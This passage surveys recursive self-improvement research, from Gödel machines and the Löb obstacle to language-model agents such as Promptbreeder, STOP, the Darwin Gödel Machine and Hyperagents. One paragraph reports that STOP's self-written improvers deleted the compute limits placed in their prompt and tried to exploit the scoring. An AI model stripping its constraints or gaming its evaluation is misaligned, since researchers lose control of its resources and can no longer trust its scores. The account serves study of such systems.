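*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) contrasts Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents with the Gödel machine. Their agents must prove that an action achieves a fixed goal, while a Gödel machine compares the expected utility of two actions, which is often easier. If a rewrite improves only how the machine acts and leaves its proof searcher unchanged, the same searcher runs whether or not the machine switches, so doubts about the searcher affect both sides of the comparison in much the same way.

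Rewrites of the proof searcher itself are harder to justify. Schmidhuber suggests it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of one of its subroutines is worth the few steps this takes. But a faster searcher helps by finding rewrites sooner, which is useful only if those rewrites are good. If the axioms allowed a proof of some harmful rewrite, the faster searcher would find it earlier. The obvious way to exclude this is to prove that whatever the axioms prove is true, but Löb's theorem rules out such a proof. The machine may be able to justify a particular rewrite in another way, for example by proving that the new searcher makes the same switches at the same times and leaves more computing time for other work, but it has no general argument for such rewrites.

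*Gödel Machines* appeared ten years before Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper, and its list of frequently asked questions includes a related one about what prevents later self-changes from being destructive. Schmidhuber answers that the machine makes the first change only after proving that the change is useful, taking into account all the changes that follow. This protects the machine from bad rewrites. The Löb obstacle does not contradict his theorem, which concerns rewrites for which the machine has found a proof. But it is a reason to think that the machine would seldom find a proof for the rewrites that matter most to recursive self-improvement, those that change how it improves itself.

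Schmidhuber also notes that a machine that treats its theorems as only probable avoids certain consistency problems. This may be a solution, but he does not work out how such a machine would come to rely on its own probabilities.

Others have tried several ways around the obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests allowing the successor to think but not to act, so that it serves as a theorem-proving assistant. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean preventing it from changing some of its code. The restriction resembles the small "meta-level" that Lenat protected in EURISKO, and it gives up the full self-reference that distinguished the Gödel machine. A commenter on *seeking collaborators*, a later Alignment Forum post about this line of research, would accept that loss and prefers to assume a "fixed meta level"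 in the learning algorithm, because it might make the system's behaviour easier to predict while still allowing it to become very powerful.

Another option is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences about its own reasoning, and presents two that remain consistent. Such logics may suit an agent's beliefs about the world. But a Gödel machine must also reason about what its own proof searcher will prove, and provability in any theory strong enough to describe a computer's operation satisfies all the conditions of Löb's theorem.

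Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proves a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited memory and time. The limit on the length of proofs a real machine can write therefore does not remove the problem by itself. Critch also shows that the theorem can be useful. Two programs that can read each other's code can use it to prove that they will both cooperate, even if they are written differently.

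MIRI made the wider problem part of its research programme: how can an agent have good reason to trust a successor that is cleverer than itself, and whose actions it therefore cannot predict in detail? In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein list this problem as "Vingean reflection", after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

### Who cited whom

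*Gödel Machines* lists 63 references, including Schmidhuber's 1987 thesis, his 1993 paper on the self-referential weight matrix, and Lenat's work. The thesis and the 1993 paper appear together in one sentence, in a list of methods whose changes are not provably optimal. Schmidhuber names two of Hutter's methods as the Gödel machine's closest relatives, and its proof searcher applies Levin search. The thesis contributed the aim of merging all meta-levels into one, but the machine's methods came from other work.

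The references include nothing by Good, Vinge or Yudkowsky. Schmidhuber writes that there had been "little work in this vein" on self-improving machines outside his own laboratories in Munich and Lugano. He meant technical work, and at that point seed AI was an idea that no one had built.

Writers on the intelligence explosion, in turn, neglected Schmidhuber. The introduction to Chalmers's 2010 article traces the history of the idea from Good through Solomonoff and Vinge to Yudkowsky and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. It lists academics who had discussed the subject, including Bostrom and the roboticist Hans Moravec, but not Schmidhuber. Yudkowsky likewise opens *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* with Good's definition of the ultraintelligent machine.

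None of this shows that Yudkowsky or Bostrom took anything from the thesis or the 1993 papers. The resemblance between seed AI and the PSALM is weak evidence of influence, because both had a common ancestor in EURISKO, which Schmidhuber's thesis named as a source and Yudkowsky discussed as an early attempt at self-improvement. Later technical work that refers to Schmidhuber usually cites the Gödel machine. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* discusses it using a 2009 paper by Schmidhuber, and Moser and colleagues cite the 2003 paper along with the work on Löb's theorem.

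Chalmers had worked on both learning to learn and the intelligence explosion. He did his experiment on evolving learning rules at Indiana University, and he recalls that he began to think about an intelligence explosion there as a graduate student in the early 1990s. He writes that it felt like his own idea but that he had probably absorbed it from others, and the example he gives is Moravec's 1988 book about the future of robots rather than research on learning to learn. In 1996 he argued on Australian television that an intelligence explosion was possible, in a discussion with Lenat and others.

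### The claim to priority

Schmidhuber joined the debate directly in 2012 with *Philosophers & futurists, catch up*, a commentary on Chalmers's article. In the abstract, he argues that progress towards self-improving AI was already much further along than many philosophers and futurists realized. In his reply to the 26 commentaries, Chalmers counts Schmidhuber among the four contributors who wholeheartedly expected a singularity, so the two did not disagree about whether an intelligence explosion was likely.

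The following year MIRI published *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a book in which Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argue about how sudden an intelligence explosion would be. In the front matter MIRI, Yudkowsky's own institute, calls him "the foremost researcher on Friendly AI and recursive self-improvement". That description is hard to reconcile with Schmidhuber's view of the field.

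Schmidhuber set out that view in the 2017 slides, where he described Good's contribution as "informal remarks" on an intelligence explosion and listed "concrete algorithms" of his own from 1987, 1993, 1994 and 2003. The bibliography labels the thesis "First concrete RSI", RSI meaning recursive self-improvement. This label is newer than the work. In 2003 he described his earlier research as learning to learn, metalearning, self-improvement and self-optimization, and did not connect it with Good.

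Good's argument is informal, but he and Schmidhuber made different kinds of contribution. Good predicted what would follow if machines became better designers than people, but gave no method for building such a machine. Schmidhuber designed methods by which a program might improve itself, but none of them shows that the improvement would accelerate or pass human ability. Someone could therefore accept all of Schmidhuber's designs and reject Good's prediction, or the reverse.

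EURISKO, which was running before 1987, is the more serious rival for "first concrete design". In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber calls it "human-assisted" and "non-autonomous", but also "self-modifying". If a design has to be autonomous to count, EURISKO does not qualify. If it also needs a convincing way of assigning credit, the PSALM does not qualify either, by Schmidhuber's own account of 1994. The earliest candidate on his list with both a credit rule for its self-modifications and experiments to support it is then the self-modifying program of 1994.

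## Agents that rewrite their own code, 2023 to 2026

Self-modifying programs attracted new interest in 2023, when researchers began using large language models to write the modifications. Random mutation and crossover usually break a program. A language model's changes are more likely to make sense because it has learned from human text and code. A person can also tell it in words what the changes should achieve.

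The systems described here rewrite a model's prompts or its scaffold without changing its weights. Prompts are the instructions the model receives. A scaffold is an ordinary program that determines when to call the model, what to ask it and what to do with the answers. A coding agent is a model whose scaffold lets it run commands and edit files.

### Prompts that change prompts

Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023), in *Promptbreeder*, describe a system from Google DeepMind that closely resembles meta-evolution, the 1987 scheme in which programs that modify programs also evolve. A task-prompt tells the model how to approach a question, a mutation-prompt how to rewrite a task-prompt, and a hyper-mutation prompt how to rewrite a mutation-prompt:

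new task-prompt = LLM(mutation-prompt + task-prompt)

new mutation-prompt = LLM(hyper-mutation prompt + mutation-prompt)

LLM(…) is the model's reply, and + joins two texts. One mutation-prompt is "Make a variant of the prompt." The researchers wrote the hyper-mutation prompt, which asks the model to summarize and improve an instruction. This prompt never changes, and it takes the place of the fixed operator that the topmost pool of meta-evolution would have needed.

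Promptbreeder has a population of 50 units, typically with two task-prompts and one mutation-prompt each. It picks two units, scores their task-prompts on 100 random questions and overwrites the loser with a mutated copy of the winner. Meta-evolution would have scored each modifier separately by the programs it produced, which takes a great many runs. In Promptbreeder, a mutation-prompt survives if the task-prompts in its unit do well. This takes much less computation, but a poor mutation-prompt can survive for a long time beside a good task-prompt.

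On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the best evolved prompt led to 83.9 per cent correct answers, compared with 80.2 for a rival method with a single fixed mutation-prompt. The winning prompt was little more than the word "SOLUTION", so the search had found a phrase that happened to work rather than a better explanation of how to do mathematics. Fernando and colleagues removed the self-referential parts of the system one at a time, and nearly every removal lowered the scores. However, the most useful part was the initial rewording of the task-prompts, which has little to do with improving the method of improvement.

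### An improver applied to itself

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, merged the levels instead. Their starting point is a short program called an improver. It receives a solution to some task and a way of scoring solutions, asks the model GPT-4 for several better versions, and returns the best. An improver is also a program that a score can rate, so it can receive its own code as the solution to improve:

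*I*ₜ = *I*ₜ₋₁(*û*, *I*ₜ₋₁, *L*)

*I*ₜ is the improver after *t* rounds, *L* is the language model, and *û* is the average score of the task solutions that an improver produces. Meta-evolution would have scored the second pool in much the same way. But STOP has no third pool, because the program that improves solutions also improves itself, as in the single-level design of 1987. The score measures only how well an improver improves solutions, and the researchers assume that an improver that is good at this will also be good at improving improvers.

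The researchers tested STOP on a puzzle in which some unknown positions in a string of ten bits determine its label, and some of the labels are wrong. Over five runs with GPT-4, the average score rose during the first three rounds. With two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, the average fell because the improver got worse as it rewrote itself. One of GPT-4's improvers also beat the original improver on five other tasks that had not been used to develop it. The score rose from 21.2 to 75.1 per cent on a type of logic problem, but only from 20.6 to 22.1 per cent on an assignment problem.

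The improvers that GPT-4 wrote used beam search, simulated annealing and genetic algorithms, all standard methods that would have been in its training data. GPT-4 reused genetic algorithms, which Schmidhuber had wanted to replace with methods that a system discovers for itself. It also proposed some scaffolding techniques that researchers published only after its training data ended.

The experiment had a familiar problem with the top-level rule. Zelikman and colleagues first wrote the limits on computing time into the improver's prompt, but later improvers deleted them and tried to exploit the scoring. The researchers therefore moved the limits into the scoring function, which the improver could read but not change. They did not call the result full recursive self-improvement, because the language model stayed the same.

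### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (DGM; Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lets a complete coding agent modify its own code. It tests each change on programming tasks, whereas the Gödel machine required a proof before every change. The researchers chose programming because editing its own code is a programming task for the agent, so an agent that gets better at the tests should also get better at modifying itself.

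The system starts with one simple agent, built around the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. It then repeats these steps:

1. Choose a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. Let the parent examine the logs of its own tests, propose a new feature and write it into a copy of its code.
3. Test the new agent.
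4. Add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its score divided by one more than its number of offspring, so the chance falls with each offspring but never reaches zero. An agent that solves 40 per cent of the tasks and has three offspring has a weight of 0.10, and one that solves 30 per cent and has none has a weight of 0.30. The weaker agent is therefore three times as likely to be the next parent.

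To limit testing, a new agent first attempts ten tasks and gets more only if it does reasonably well. Even so, a run of 80 iterations on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects, took about two weeks. The other main test, Polyglot, covers several programming languages. The table compares the first agent with the best one from each run, including tests with models or tasks that the run had not used.

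| Test | First agent (% solved) | Best agent (% solved) |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Polyglot | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| SWE-bench agent on Polyglot | 14.2 | 28.9 |
| Polyglot agent on SWE-bench | 20.0 | 24.5 |
| SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |

The best agents could view a file by line number and replace single passages instead of whole files. They also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best one. The tools account for some of the gain, and the extra computing time per task probably does too. If an agent solves a problem 30 per cent of the time, three independent attempts give it a 66 per cent chance of at least one correct solution, although the model still has to select a correct one.

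Two comparison runs show which parts of the system mattered. In the first, the original agent made all the modifications, so later agents could get better at programming, but the agent modifying them could not improve. This run progressed well at first and then slowed, while the full system kept improving. This control, of a kind Schmidhuber's 1994 experiments lacked, supports the claim that the full system's later agents were better at making changes.

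In the second comparison, the system kept only its latest working version, so one bad change made the next improvement harder. With the archive, two ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench, at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, but scores then recovered. The success-story algorithm might well have undone the changes that produced those two agents.

The agents could not alter the language model, the tests, the archive or the rule for choosing parents. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, adds that the procedure for turning test logs into a proposed feature was also hand-written and fixed. The DGM could therefore become better at carrying out a proposed change, but it could not rewrite the procedure that proposed changes. The 2025 paper also leaves open whether a longer run would have kept improving. The comparison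 with a fixed modifier shows that the gains built on one another, but not that they accelerated.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

The DGM favours parents with high test scores on the assumption that good programmers make good modifiers. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a paper that Schmidhuber co-authored and that first appeared in October 2025, found this assumption unreliable. Their Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) takes its name from the biologist Julian Huxley's term "clade", an ancestor together with all its descendants. It judges a parent by the results of its whole clade:

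estimated promise = tests passed by the clade / tests attempted by the clade

For example, suppose agent A passes 6 of its 10 tests, and its three descendants pass 5, 4 and 5 of theirs. Agent B passes only 4 of 10, but its three descendants pass 6, 7 and 7. A's clade (A and its descendants) has passed 20 of 40 tests and B's has passed 24 of 40, so HGM is more likely to choose B as the next parent, even though A itself passed more tests than B. The choice is partly random, so that agents with few tests are sometimes chosen too.

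Like the success-story algorithm, HGM evaluates an early change by what follows it, but it can compare several branches from the same ancestor instead of relying on a single history. A descendant that does well by luck can still make its ancestors look better than they are.

The researchers tested how well each method's scores predicted the best result among an agent's later descendants, leaving out the test results most directly tied to that outcome. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, HGM's estimate had a correlation of 0.78 with the best result, compared with 0.29 for the DGM's scores. A correlation of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means none. These figures give more weight to agents with more tests. Without the weighting, the gap is much smaller on SWE-bench, at 0.51 against 0.41, but larger on Polyglot.

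Each method started with an agent that solved 24 of the 60 SWE-bench tasks. After 800 task attempts, the best agent solved 34 with HGM, 32 with the DGM and 30 with the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), another system that edits its own code. SICA had run into repeated errors less than halfway through. HGM's two-task lead over the DGM could easily be chance. The difference in computing time is clearer, with HGM using 517 processor hours and the DGM 1,231. HGM tests agents one task at a time and can stop testing a poor one early, and it runs more of the work in parallel.

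In a longer run on all 500 tasks of this version of SWE-bench, HGM raised the share solved from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent. The resulting agent solved 40.1 per cent of a set of unseen tasks, compared with 34.8 per cent for its starting version and 39.6 per cent for SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent using the same model. So HGM produced a scaffold about as good as a leading human-designed one, which is what "human-level" means in the paper's title, although the model inside the scaffold was still designed by humans.

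Wang and colleagues also prove that a system with access to the true promise of every clade could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score counts, that tests are repeatable, that proofs use no resources and that every modification uses the same share of the budget. These assumptions remove much of the original Gödel machine's difficulty, because it had to earn reward throughout a single life and use its own resources to search for proofs. HGM must also estimate a clade's future performance from its past performance, so the theorem supports the method but does not guarantee that the program will make the same decisions as a Gödel machine.

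### Making the procedure for change editable

The 2026 *Hyperagents* paper removes the DGM's hand-written step. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent that solves problems and a meta agent that modifies the whole program, including itself. In principle this is the arrangement of the 1987 PSALM, with Python as the language and a language model making the edits. Gödel Agent, a system from 2024, already rewrote its own improvement procedure. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes its method as "monkey patching", which means replacing parts of a program in memory while it runs.

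Zhang and colleagues wanted a method that would also work outside programming, where skill at the task is little evidence of skill at self-modification. Their hyperagents learned to predict whether a conference would accept a research paper, and to design reward functions, the formulas used to score a simulated robot's performance during training. The table gives each version's median scores, over five runs, on tasks reserved for the final test.

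| Version | Paper review | Reward design |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| DGM, designed for programming | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| DGM, adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents, meta agent fixed | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The zeros for paper review exaggerate the gain. The first agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, and an agent using the right format could score about 0.5 by tossing a coin. The hyperagents' lead over the hand-adapted DGM was not statistically significant on either task, and on programming they did about as well as the original DGM. The main achievement is that nobody had to adapt the procedure to each task.

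The researchers then tested whether the meta agents had learned something general about making improvements. They gave meta agents from the first two tasks 50 attempts to produce a better agent for a third task, which was grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. During this test, the meta agents could not change themselves.

| Carried over from the earlier runs | Median gain in grading score |
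|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.000 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

This is the clearest evidence of learning to learn from any of the self-referential systems described so far. Almost all of the benefit came from the meta agents, the part of the system that makes changes. They had added a record of every version's scores and a memory of what had gone wrong. According to one entry, a recent change had made the paper reviewer accept 94 per cent of submissions, and the next change set clearer criteria for rejection.

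Here too, part of the gain came from fixing the output format, which had also kept the first grading agents' scores at zero. The head start mattered less over longer runs. After 200 iterations of self-modification, hyperagents with inherited meta agents reached 0.640 and those starting afresh reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant.

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents and Gödel Agent as "fully open-ended systems". For Hyperagents, this is a stronger claim than Zhang and colleagues make in their own paper. The language model, tasks and tests were all fixed, and so was the method of choosing parents, except in a preliminary experiment. They write that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

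### Did later improvements come faster?

*RSIFlow* (2026) tests this more directly. Each successive version of a meta agent modifies the same starting agent, so any difference in the results should come from the meta agent.

| Meta agent | Programming | Tool use | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting agent) | 48.3 | 29.7 | 34.5 |
| Version 0 | 48.3 | 30.4 | 44.6 |
| Version 1 | 46.3 | 31.2 | 45.0 |
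| Version 2 | 67.9 | 31.5 | 44.0 |
| Version 3 | 67.1 | 31.8 | 50.6 |
| Version 4 | 68.9 | 30.8 | 54.1 |

In programming, the meta agent improved greatly once and then stayed about the same. In question answering, it improved in the last two versions, and in tool use it hardly improved. Later versions were therefore better at making improvements in two of the three areas, but they did not get steadily better from one version to the next.

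*Organon* (2026) applies self-modifying agents to scientific and engineering problems. The agent first revised itself after a median of four attempts. In seven runs, nothing beat the starting program until the agent had revised itself, often because the original set-up had a systematic fault, such as parts of the system that did not know the required output format. In many other runs, most of the gain followed the first revisions. In a third group, the later search was a long refinement of an already strong configuration, with occasional revisions to get past a plateau. This pattern fits a crude starting point with obvious faults better than an intelligence explosion.

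Useful changes may also become harder to recognize. In *MetaShare* (2026), meta agents work in parallel and share a list of failed modifications so that they do not repeat one another's mistakes. After one review of the list, all three meta agents stopped repeating a recipe and tried different kinds of change. But the list also includes changes that made no difference to the score. Some of these could lead to later improvements, which is why the DGM keeps agents with such changes in its archive.

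The next table shows how much of itself each main system can change and which of Schmidhuber's early works its paper cites.

| System | Can change | Cannot change | Early work cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptbreeder | Task-prompts and mutation-prompts | Model, hyper-mutation prompt, selection rule | Fast weights (1992), 1993 network, Gödel machine |
| STOP | The improver | Model, scoring | 1987 thesis, Gödel machine |
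| DGM | The agent's tools and workflow | Model, tests, selection rule, step that proposes changes | 1987 thesis, 1993 network, Gödel machine |
| HGM | The agent's tools and workflow | Model, tests, selection rule | 1987 thesis, 1993 network, success-story algorithm, Gödel machine |
| Hyperagents | The agent and its procedure for making changes | Model, tests, selection rule in the main experiments | 1993 network, Gödel machine |

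The DGM and HGM explicitly draw on the Gödel machine, taking its name and setting out to replace its proofs. Schmidhuber's 1987 thesis appears mostly in lists of early work. Zelikman and colleagues, for instance, say only that it highlights some of the same principles. Wang and colleagues go further and count it among "concrete algorithms for self-improving agents", much as Schmidhuber did in his 2017 slides. Promptbreeder is the system most like meta-evolution, but its discussion of self-reference begins with the 1993 network, so the similarity does not seem to come from borrowing.

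### What laboratories meant by the phrase in 2026

By 2026 "recursive self-improvement" had become a business term and was used more loosely. In January, Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) applied it to models that keep learning after their training has ended. Such a model need not change how it learns. Efrati reports in *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On ‘RSI’* that Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, called recursive self-improvement a "key part of the investment thesis" behind the industry's spending on computing. Efrati explains the term as AI that can automatically create better versions of itself. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), OpenAI had hired the researcher Lilian Weng to lead work on recursive self-improvement.

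In an interview published on 29 November 2026, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that AI systems were helping scientists design, train and debug their successors. Kavukcuoglu also linked this help to a faster release schedule. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, counts four Gemini 4 models released between 13 October and 18 November, and notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process ran on its own.

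Kavukcuoglu's account does not show that each improvement makes the next one come faster. Progress may stay steady while AI does a growing share of the work, if each improvement is harder to find than the last. Four releases in five weeks are weak evidence of acceleration, because they are variants of one generation of models and a company can choose when to release them.

When laboratories use a model to help build its successor, the successor has new weights and may have a new architecture and training method, all of which the self-modifying agents leave fixed. But the model does not rewrite its own learning rule, and people still decide what to train and whether the result is good enough. This process is closer to Good's idea of machines that design other machines than to the learners of 1987 and 1993, although Good's machines would no longer have needed people.
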